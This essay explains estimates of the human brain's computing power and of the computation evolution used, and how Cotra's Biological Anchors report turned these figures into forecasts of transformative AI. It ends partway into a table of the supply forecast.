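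The method depends most on choosing the right level of detail. If a simulation has to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, even one FLOP per update brings the total to 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP/s. In another study that Carlsmith discusses, researchers trained a neural network to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron. Their network needs about 10^10 FLOP/s, so simulating every neuron in the brain this way would take about 10^21 FLOP/s.

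The method could also overestimate the brain's computing power. Carlsmith tried it on a V100, an Nvidia chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times a second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10^14 the chip actually performs. Engineers can avoid this error because they know to count the chip's arithmetic units instead of its transistors, but neuroscientists don't yet know what to count in a brain.

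### The other three methods

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, and scales up the machine's compute to the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina. Carlsmith added two newer neural networks that predict the signals leaving the retina, and estimated that they would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, volume, synapses or something else. Together, the choices of retina estimate and scaling factor produce a range of eight orders of magnitude.

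For the visual cortex, Carlsmith starts from EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. It takes 10^9 FLOP per image, and people recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. His middle estimate assumes that fully human-level recognition takes 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that the task uses 1 per cent of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the whole brain's. Dividing 10^12 by that share of the brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He calls both assumptions "very made-up" and doubts that the share has a true value, comparing the question to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

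The limit method starts from the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform about 10^21 low-precision operations a second. But the brain's operations may not resemble a computer's. If some event in a neuron used little energy but took thousands of FLOP to imitate, the compute needed to match the brain could exceed this limit. Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely, partly because several experts were confident that it is, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

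He looked only briefly at the communication method. His shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), describes two attempts to use it. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, roughly estimated that the brain moves information no better than a V100 does, so perhaps it computes no more than a V100 either. AI Impacts treated spikes through synapses as messages and found that leading supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each message they pass per second. Applying that ratio to the brain gives the higher range in the table. Both attempts assume that evolution balanced computation against communication roughly as computer designers do.

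### Enough, necessary, and what the brain does

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, which he thought could be very difficult to create. He gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He also warned that experts disagree, and that the ones he interviewed may lean towards low figures.

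People often shorten this to "the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s", which is a different claim. 10^15 FLOP/s is enough if some program running at that speed could do everything a brain can, and necessary only if no slower program could. Studying the brain can't establish that it is necessary, because the brain is only one way of doing the job. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If there are 100,000, that many are enough to build a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, someone who multiplies two long numbers in their head uses a great many spikes on a job that takes a computer one FLOP. Christiano, however, expects the brain to perform some tasks with close to the greatest possible efficiency. If he is right, the brain's figure is better evidence of the minimum.

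The brain may not have a single value in FLOP/s, since neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic. Any estimate therefore depends on what a computer would have to match. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes simulation, which gives the same outputs as a brain, from emulation, which does so through the same internal causes. Carlsmith asked only about outputs. The report calls the hardware requirements for emulation "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs.

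A forecast could therefore use 10^15 operations per second as an upper bound on the hardware needed for human-level AI, but not as evidence that such AI can't arrive before computers reach that speed.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent work hasn't narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, says published estimates run from 10^15 to 10^17, and attributes the spread to differences in what people count. Counting only the spikes that cross synapses gives the low end. Adding the processing in a neuron's branches before it fires, and then the slower effects of other chemicals and cells, raises the total by orders of magnitude.

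*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives newer estimates well above Carlsmith's: 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and 6.2 × 10^18 when calculated from the brain's storage capacity. The first range assumes 86 billion neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP each time a neuron fires, and 1,000 to 2,000 firings a second, the fastest a neuron can physically fire. At an average of one firing per second, the same calculation gives about 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, which is inside Carlsmith's range. The first range is higher because it assumes that every neuron fires at top speed all the time, which the brain's energy supply rules out.

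Zanichelli and colleagues provide some evidence that Carlsmith's method of counting spikes instead of time steps is practical. They estimate that a simulation that updates synapses only when a spike arrives needs a couple of orders of magnitude less computing than one that updates everything every tenth of a millisecond, although the saving can shrink in dense, busy networks. Their estimate doesn't show whether such a simple model of a synapse is good enough to reproduce human abilities.

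### The software condition

Human-level AI needs both sufficient hardware and the software to run on it, so a forecaster has to estimate a date for each and take the later one. Carlsmith's figure helps only with the hardware date. He acknowledges this, writing that his best guesses don't imply AI as capable as the brain "anytime soon".

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how far apart the two dates can be. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even at Carlsmith's highest allowance of a million FLOP/s per neuron, simulating them would take 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s, less than Moravec allowed for a single retina. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Models have since reproduced specific behaviours, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who consider the shortage of data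 a more fundamental limit than hardware. A wiring map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how each cell responds.

Computers can now simulate about as many neurons as a human brain has, but nobody has measured how the parts of any human brain are connected in enough detail to copy it. *CerebroSim* (2026), which presents a simulator for 100 trillion synapses, describes an earlier model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses running on 14,012 graphics chips. That model had about as many neurons as a human brain and about half of the lowest estimate of its synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work at this scale as feasibility studies with simplified biology.

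AI developers get their software by training instead, and training takes far more computing than running the result. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. A developer might therefore have a computer that could run a human-level model but is far too slow to train one. Training also needs data, and nobody knew in 2020 which abilities a given amount of training would produce. Cotra's report tries to estimate the compute needed for training, using Carlsmith's figure.

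### Hardware that arrived first

Hardware fast enough to match Carlsmith's central figure already existed when he published it. The table compares the peak speeds of four machines with that figure and with the top of his mechanistic range. Real programs don't reach these peak speeds.

| Machine | Peak FLOP/s | Brains at 10^15 | Brains at 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 chip, about $10,000 in 2020 | 10^14 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
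| H100 chip | 10^15 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Fugaku supercomputer, about $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 400 | 4 |
| xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 H100s | 10^20 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

If the requirement were 10^21, Colossus would still be ten times too slow.

In 2020, ten V100s had a combined speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and cost about $100,000. Grace thought a machine that could replace a well-paid worker would be worth ten times as much. A forecaster who combined Moravec's method with Carlsmith's figure would have concluded that human-level AI was already due, although nobody had the software for it.

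The absence of human-level AI could mean that 10^15 FLOP/s isn't enough, or that it is enough and the software was missing. What AI models have done since 2020 is more informative. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, at two operations per parameter. Writing 50 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads, would take it about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 4 per cent of Carlsmith's figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models, but a model would have to use ten trillion parameters for every token to need 10^15 FLOP/s at that speed.

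Models can now do many day-long software tasks, so the first of Carlsmith's examples no longer looks remote. If the leading models run at anything like these speeds, they support his claim that 10^15 operations per second is enough, at least for writing code and doing mathematics. They are weaker evidence about tasks that models still do badly. Much of the improvement since 2020 came when machines that could run a brain's worth of operations, by his estimate, were already on sale. Developers achieved it by training with more compute and better methods. A forecast based on running speed leaves these out, so the hardware date was a poor guide to when capable models would arrive.

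FLOP/s also overstates progress in hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed of reading from memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over a decade, that is growth of roughly 240-fold, 10-fold and 5-fold. Memory and the links between chips are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations of mammal brains. Carlsmith assumed that a computer would have enough of both, which is reasonable for his question, but a forecaster who tracks only FLOP/s will miss their slower growth.

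### Parameters and synapses

A popular version of the same argument compares the number of parameters in a model with the number of synapses in a brain, since both are connection strengths that change with learning. Llama 3.1 has 4 × 10^11 parameters, and the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or 250 to 2,500 times as many. If parameter counts doubled every year, models would match the brain's synapse count between 2032 and 2035, 8 to 11 years after Llama 3.1's release.

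This comparison assumes that one parameter does the work of one synapse. A model like Llama uses every parameter for every token, or 50 times a second at the speed above, while an average synapse receives at most about one spike a second. Counting uses per second instead of connections gives 2 × 10^13 for the model and 10^13 to 10^15 for the brain. This shrinks the brain's lead to a factor of 50 at most, and the model is ahead if the brain's lowest figure is right. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, whereas one study that Carlsmith cites finds at least 4.7 bits of information at a synapse, and another suggests that some synapses have as few as two distinguishable strengths. But a synapse may need several changing quantities to describe it, and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain might also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which far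 outnumber its synapses.

Like Moravec, we can check the conversion against a smaller brain. *CerebroSim* describes a simulation of the whole mouse cortex with 26 billion synapses. Llama 3.1 has about fifteen times as many parameters, so by this conversion it should have roughly the abilities of a very intelligent mouse. But it can write an essay, which no mouse can, and it can't find its way through a field or raise young, as mice do.

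Even a computer that matched the brain's numbers perfectly would still need suitable software. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. A model with 10^15 parameters, as many as the highest estimate of the brain's synapses, would take up two petabytes at 16 bits per parameter. El Capitan's operators could fill that space with random numbers, but the model would be useless until someone trained it.

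## Counting the computation of evolution

An estimate of the brain's operations per second leaves out the computation it took to find the brain's design. Natural selection produced that design over hundreds of millions of years by trying out a vast number of animals. One way to measure that computation is to add up all the operations that nervous systems have performed, from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. The total is in FLOP, so a forecaster can compare it directly with the training compute of an AI model. The argument is that if this much computation was enough for a blind process to produce human intelligence, it should be enough for engineers too.

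### The sum

Cotra estimated this total in Biological Anchors, where it carried a weight of 10 per cent in her forecast. She multiplied three rough numbers:

- Animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago. That is 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.
- About 10^21 animals were alive at any one time. This is the middle of a range, 10^20 to 10^22, for the number of nematodes, the group of tiny worms that includes *C. elegans*.
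- Each animal performed about 10^4 FLOP/s, her figure for a nematode.

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Tiny animals dominate the sum because they are so numerous and have existed for so long. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s per human brain, one person performs as much computation as 10^11 nematodes, and seven billion people perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, close to the 10^25 FLOP/s of all nematodes. But the human population reached that size only recently. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, put the population before farming below ten million, which gives at most 10^22 FLOP/s. Over the roughly 300,000 years of our species' existence, that rate adds up to about 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of Cotra's total.

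Nearly all of the 10^41 comes from the everyday activity of animals with worm-sized nervous systems. Cotra treats nematodes as typical of our ancestors, but our line split from theirs at least 560 million years ago, so we can't have inherited any improvement in nematode brains since then.

Cotra's total is 2 × 10^14 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, developers would reach it in about 20 years. If budgets stopped growing and only the chips improved, it would take about 83 years.

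### Why published totals differ

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons rather than animals. They gave each of the world's 10^19 insects as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s to run, and one that reproduces its electrical behaviour realistically takes 1.2 million. More detailed models need up to 10,000 times more than the realistic one, while models that lump neurons together can need a thousandth as much as the simple one.

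Shulman and Bostrom calculated that a computer would have to run at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s to replay a billion years of evolution in one year, although the lowest inputs they list multiply to 10^34 FLOP/s. Over a year, the speeds they give add up to between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP.

With the simple neuron model, their method gives a total of 3 × 10^44, about 3,000 times Cotra's. They assume about 30 times as many neurons, 30 times as many operations per second for each neuron, and a period three times as long. Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s for a nematode with about 300 neurons is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, whereas Carlsmith's figure for the human brain is 10,000 per neuron. Human neurons have many more connections, so a lower number for worms is reasonable, but how much lower is a guess. At the human rate, Cotra's total would be 3 × 10^43.

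Other estimates differ because they are based on different quantities. Ahuja and Schmidt collected several in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Ege Erdil divided the energy the Earth receives from the Sun by the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit. He then reduced the result by more than ten orders of magnitude, because real systems are inefficient and most sunlight doesn't contribute to evolution. The blogger Meandering Moose counted atoms and assumed one operation per atom per second.

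| Estimate | What it counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Solar energy, converted at the efficiency of a human body or brain | 2 × 10^40 or 6 × 10^40 |
| Cotra | Nervous systems of nematode size | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | Neurons, mostly in insects | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 |
| Erdil | Solar energy, starting from the physical minimum per bit | 10^45 |
| Meandering Moose | Atoms in living things and their surroundings | 10^60 |

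Ahuja and Schmidt prefer their lower figure as an upper bound because they reason that most organisms turn energy into computation less efficiently than people do. But they also point out that any estimate based on energy has a gap, because simulating a natural process can take more energy than the process itself. The Sun's energy limits how much computing nature did, but an engineer might need more than that to imitate it.

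### The cost of a world

An upper bound on the computation of evolution must be enough to rerun it, but Cotra's sum of 10^41 FLOP does not include simulating an environment. If someone spent all of it on simulated nervous systems, the animals would have nothing to see, eat or run away from, so there would be no basis for selection.

Nuño Sempere raised this objection and suggested two reference points. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated the computation needed to run each for a billion years. A computer that can play the video game Minecraft would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a supercomputer that simulates the atmosphere would use about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible next to 10^41, but a Minecraft world has few inhabitants and a weather model has none.

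The total depends on how much environmental detail each animal needs. If simulating the environment took as much computation as simulating the brains, the total would only double. That much computation for the environment could run one Minecraft computer for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface, but each patch would have to accommodate 50 million worms. If every worm needed its own Minecraft computer, the total would rise to 5 × 10^48.

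Cotra thought that simulating the environment would probably not take up most of the computation. A model that learns from text needs almost no environment, and for programs that play video games, running the game takes about as much computation as running the player. These points are reasonable for training AI but less helpful for rerunning evolution, which took place in a physical world full of other animals.

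Shulman and Bostrom accept that nature had a realistic world without having to simulate one, and that copying it down to the last particle would be hopeless. Evolving robots in the real world could not replace the simulation, because it might take millions of years. But they doubt that a copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. An engineer could build a simpler world that rewards abstract reasoning, and could test a creature's abilities with far fewer operations than its brain would perform in a lifetime.

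An engineer could also avoid much of evolution's waste. A lot of natural selection goes into contests between immune systems and parasites, mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring, and selection often works against intelligence because big brains use a lot of energy and mature slowly. Shulman and Bostrom thought avoiding this waste could cut the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they found no basis for choosing between these figures.

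These savings make the total look too high, but the evolutionary figure is appealing because the process has worked once. Nobody knows whether a smaller, simpler world with a different test of fitness would produce intelligence at all. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to describe the least detailed world that would be enough. They gave up partly because the answer would have rested on speculation about what evolution might need rather than on what it used. Jennifer Lin, another critic they discuss, adds that the simulated animals would need brains that could vary in as many ways as real ones, and researchers don't know how to specify that range of designs.

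### Whether evolution was lucky

Even a perfect copy of the Earth might not produce intelligence again. Shulman and Bostrom contrast the possibility that most planets with life eventually produce something as intelligent as people with the possibility that only one in 10^1000 does. Either way, anyone able to ask the question lives on a planet where it happened, which is an example of an observation selection effect. If success takes many planets' worth of attempts, the computation of one planet where it happened is not an upper bound on the computation needed to evolve intelligence.

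How much we can learn from our existence depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Imagine that a coin toss decides whether ten people or a thousand are created, each alone in a room, and you wake up in one of the rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who exist, so waking up gives you no evidence about how the coin landed. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers, so you should think the larger group is a hundred times as likely as the smaller one.

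The Self-Indication Assumption nearly rules out the one-in-10^1000 case, because it would leave far fewer observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, we can't distinguish the two cases just from the fact that we evolved, so we have to rely on the details of evolutionary history.

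The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever on separate branches. No selection effect requires intelligence to appear on branches other than our own, so these cases suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal is not extraordinarily hard. They don't show how hard it was to get from there to human ability, or how much luck was involved before the branches divided. An octopus brain may also work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thought.

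Timing gives a further clue. Suppose intelligence required *n* hard steps in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than the whole period in which the Earth can support life. The chance of completing them all within a time *t* is then proportional to *t* to the power *n*. Life has had about 4.4 billion years out of a possible 5.5 billion, so among the planets that succeed,

share that finish as early as the Earth did = (4.4 / 5.5)^n

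With three hard steps the share is 51 per cent, with seven it is 21 per cent, and with twenty it is about 1 per cent. The date when we appeared therefore makes a long series of hard steps unlikely. It does not limit how hard each step was, and a single step with odds of one in 10^1000 would still fit the dates. The physicist Brandon Carter took the dates as evidence that intelligence is rare. If it usually evolved much faster, we should probably have found ourselves earlier in the Earth's history, and it would be a coincidence if the typical time matched the life of a planet.

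The timing of the hard steps matters for AI. The origin of life may have been a fluke, but programmers don't have to repeat it. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there was probably at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Erdil, whose reasoning Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, concluded that accounting for luck should raise the estimate by at most six orders of magnitude, and not at all if the relevant abilities evolved in the last ten million years.

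### An error in a predictable direction

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* includes a scene set around 2006 in which somebody on the internet estimates that evolution took around 10^43 operations and concludes that AGI isn't coming any time soon. Yudkowsky says he dismissed the figure at the time as absurdly high. He expected researchers to find a method that needed less computation than evolution, though he didn't foresee that they would succeed with gradient descent, which now trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their parameters to reduce their errors. Rerunning evolution would require no idea of how to design a mind, but he thought people were bound to acquire some ideas, because knowledge "is a ratchet that usually only turns one way".

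On this view, 10^43 was never a middle estimate that was equally likely to be too high or too low. Yudkowsky imagines his opponents objecting that, by the same reasoning, he should have told Moravec in 1988 that AGI would need less computing power than the brain uses and would arrive before 2010. He answers that he would have called Moravec's figure an overestimate and also useless for predicting a date.

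The ratchet argument is stronger when applied to the evolutionary total than to Moravec's figure. Better knowledge reduces the computation needed to do something by a method that already works. Evolution is such a method, if we set aside the environment and luck. Moravec estimated only the computation needed to run a mind, and nobody knew how to make one, so there was no working method to improve on.

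Events so far support Yudkowsky's view that Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is too high. The known training runs behind today's models used some fourteen orders of magnitude less. For her estimate to be about right, closing the remaining gap between those models and people would have to take vastly more computation than those runs did.

Yudkowsky also suggests treating the computation needed to evolve a brain and the computation needed to run one as two ends of a range, and expecting the requirement for AGI to fall from the first towards the second as people learn more. In 1960, a researcher with an unlimited computer might have had no quicker route to AGI than an enormous evolutionary tournament between programs. By his estimate, gradient descent has since lowered the requirement by ten orders of magnitude.

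The two ends of the range are in different units, since the estimate for evolution is a total amount of computation and the estimate for the brain is a rate. Comparing them requires choosing how long the brain runs. Thirty years at 10^15 FLOP/s comes to about 10^24 FLOP, which is 17 orders of magnitude below Cotra's total for evolution. If the available computation grows fivefold a year, it takes 24 years to cross that range. If it grows only as fast as chips improve, it takes 98. A forecaster who accepts both estimates still needs to know how fast the computation requirement is moving between them.

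Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know. He calls both anchors bad and offers the range mainly to people who insist on using biology, because it at least makes them notice that the computation needed for AI changes. He also thinks progress could continue past the brain's end of the range. To illustrate how far it could go, he imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995.

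### Whether the two searches can be compared

Karnofsky agrees that 10^43 is a poor median, but he doesn't see how it could be irrelevant. He argues that people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, so the amount evolution needed should be some evidence of how much they will need. He suspects that the person in Yudkowsky's story may have meant the number as a soft upper bound.

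Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher, replied that this assumes what Yudkowsky disputes. Evolution and human research search for intelligence in very different ways, and may not even explore the same kinds of design, so anyone who uses the computation of one search to predict that of the other has to show that the two are connected. Shimi accepted that a full rerun of evolution, at a level of detail known to be sufficient, would give an upper bound on the computation needed. But he thought the bound so large, and the right level of detail so uncertain, that it had no bearing on timelines.

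Karnofsky answered that one process can need no more computation than another even if the two are very different. He is right, and an upper bound requires only that. A person who looks for a lost key by thinking about where they last had it is not searching every room, but the time a full search takes still limits how long they need to spend. That limit holds because they can always fall back on the full search, whereas nobody can yet fall back on rerunning evolution.

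A bound that nobody will reach can still affect a forecast. Someone with no other information might spread their probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between the largest known training run and the bound. With a bound of 10^41, the chance that the requirement lies within the next thousandfold increase is 21 per cent. With Meandering Moose's 10^60, it falls to 9 per cent. This method makes the chance that neural networks will succeed with a thousand times today's compute depend on how much compute a full rerun of evolution would need. That is odd, because a rerun of evolution at that scale would not come close to succeeding. Forecasters also have better information now. Ahuja and Schmidt considered Biological Anchors less informative in 2023 than it had been two years earlier, because people could by then extrapolate from what AI systems were doing.

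## How the Biological Anchors report turned brain estimates into dates

Only one of the six anchors in Cotra's forecast was based on evolution. She worked at Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky had guessed in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years. The organisation wanted to know whether that was plausible, because the answer affected how much it spent on AI and what it funded. Cotra counted AI as transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling about every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

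*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) asks how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford that much. Cotra imagined one giant training run producing a model that people would then copy and use everywhere. She told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that she didn't expect events to look like that, but that the scenario was concrete enough to date. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah identified the step that converts brain estimates into a forecast as the assumption that a trained model using about as much computation as a human brain will probably be transformative.

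Filan asked Cotra why she didn't extrapolate from what AI had already achieved. She answered that nobody agrees on what to measure. Someone who counts jobs might say that AI has automated 0.1 per cent of them and has a thousand years to go. Someone else might say that it has solved vision, hearing and language, and needs only a few more years.

### The six anchors

The table gives the median requirement for each anchor, assuming 2020 methods, and the weight Cotra gave that anchor. "Horizon" means how long each training example lasts.

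| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's operations from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model, with examples of up to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized model, with examples of up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
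| Neural network, long horizon | The same model, with examples of up to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the nervous systems in our evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | Not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs in its first 32 years. That is only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing program. Ajeya Cotra thought the figure far too low, because AI models need much more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar on about ten thousand lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with some grasp of faces, objects or language that a model would have to learn. Cotra raised the figure a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily", to 10^27. A later adjustment for what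 companies could already afford took it to 10^28.

The genome anchor starts from the 750 million bytes of information in human DNA. Evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, a much smaller search than one among the brains themselves, and perhaps researchers could do the same. Cotra doubted they could do it soon. Mice have about as much DNA as people, so on this view, training a model the size of a mouse's brain to pick up new video games as quickly as a person should have cost less than $3 million, and nobody had done it. In his blog review *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work* (2022), Scott Alexander pointed out that a Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times the size of ours. Cotra kept the anchor mainly to guess how much of a network's training has to consist of very long examples.

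### One training run, step by step

The three neural-network anchors carry 65 per cent of the weight and share one formula:

training compute = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model needs to take in as much as a person does in one second, which is three or four words for a language model. H is the length of one training example in subjective seconds, P is the number of parameters, and 1,700 × P^0.8 is the number of examples.

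Cotra set F at 10^16, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain. She told Filan that a transformative model might not need everything a brain can do, which could reduce the compute required by a factor of ten. But she added that human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature's. Eyes, for example, are smaller than cameras, have the equivalent of many more megapixels and take less energy to make. Solar panels capture more of the sun's energy than leaves but are far more expensive to manufacture.

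To estimate P, Cotra noted that most neural networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input. She guessed that a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and take about a quarter of a second to react. That gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, so a model running at 10^16 operations per second would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centred her range on 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

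The number of examples comes from the pattern in earlier training runs, where larger models needed more data:

1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 = 6.5 × 10^14 examples

That is about two examples per parameter. For the long-horizon anchor, the middle value of H is one subjective year, or 3 × 10^7 seconds, which gives

10^16 × 3 × 10^7 × 6.5 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^38 FLOP

The result is twice Cotra's stated median. For the other two anchors, the middle values of H are 32 seconds and 8.8 hours. The same calculation gives 2 × 10^32 and 2 × 10^35, which are twenty and seven times her medians, respectively. She combined ranges of values instead of single numbers, so the results needn't match exactly. But her horizons differ by a factor of a thousand and her medians by a factor of about three thousand, so she evidently rounded. Epoch AI gives 10^32 for the short horizon and 10^37 for the long one.

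The brain estimate enters the formula twice, because a model that performs more operations also has more parameters and needs more training examples. If the brain estimate is ten times higher, training compute rises by a factor of 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63. Carlsmith's range for the brain spans four orders of magnitude, so the resulting range for training compute spans more than seven.

### How long an example lasts

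Cotra's largest uncertainty was H, the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model's prediction of the next word can be checked at once. A StarCraft program may play for ten minutes before it wins or loses. A student can spend an hour on a maths problem before checking the answer, and an animal lives for years before it has reproduced or failed to. If every example lasts a thousand times longer, training takes a thousand times more compute.

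She based her argument for long horizons on how efficiently models learn. A model that could transform the economy would have to learn new jobs or new fields of science about as efficiently as people do. Gradient descent is much less efficient, and decades of work had not narrowed the gap much. So developers might have to train a model to be a good learner, which researchers call meta-learning. Evolution made people good learners by selecting over generations that lasted months or years, and finding out which of two similar models learns better could take about as long.

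As a check, she estimated the compute needed to train a model to master an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumed that each training example lasted an hour and that the model's size fell between a bee's brain and a mouse's. By her estimate, training would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $200 million at 2020 prices, so she was not surprised that nobody had demonstrated such a model.

Other considerations suggested shorter horizons. People can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, much as adults praise children for doing their homework. A long piece of reasoning may break into short steps that a model can learn separately. Some long-term skills may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI trained its Dota program with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about twenty. The program beat people mainly through fast tactics.

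A real training run would mix horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. One of Cotra's illustrations has ten kinds of skill, with horizons from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times as long as the last. A fraction *q* of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. Nobody had measured *q*, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which multiplies the compute needed for training by about 150,000.

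### The weights

Before weighting the anchors, Cotra reduced the probability of compute requirements that companies could already afford. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million. She reasoned that if 10^23 FLOP were enough for transformative AI, somebody would already have built it, or at least something hugely profitable. She therefore ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values up to 10^27, with smaller reductions for higher values. This removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's range and 10 per cent of the short-horizon anchor's.

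She then started with the largest estimate, the evolution anchor, and thought there was a 90 per cent chance that that much compute or less would be enough. She put the same chance for the long-horizon anchor at 80 per cent. She called the long-horizon anchor a "naive default" because it assumes no clever shortcut. The medium horizon seemed most likely to her, since a few shortcuts would probably work.

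The remaining 10 per cent covers the case in which every anchor is too low. Perhaps gradient descent can't find a transformative model at any affordable scale, or the brain does far more computation than Carlsmith estimated. Cotra could see a case for 25 per cent but not for 50, because AI had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution used. By her count, AlphaStar's training run used less computation than one second of evolution, and on that comparison it should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons. The forecast counts this 10 per cent as no transformative AI before 2100, so the total probability for this century can't exceed 90 per cent.

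Cotra told Filan that setting the weights was "definitely the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise", and most of her critics disputed the ones she chose. Equal weights gave a similar median date but quite different probabilities for the next five or ten years, the period Open Philanthropy cared about most.

### From a requirement to a probability for each year

The forecast for supply combines three trends:

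- In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. Cotra assumed that the price would halve every 2.5 years and stop falling once a dollar bought a million times as much.
- She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. The Manhattan Project took about 0.5 per cent of American GDP at its height.
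- Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that she set separately for each anchor. Image classifiers had improved faster, needing 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, but she expected slower progress on a newer and harder problem.

The table simplifies these assumptions. It uses 2.5 years for algorithms and a US economy of $20 trillion in 2020 that grows by 3 per cent a year.

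| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | FLOP it buys | Gain from algorithms | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
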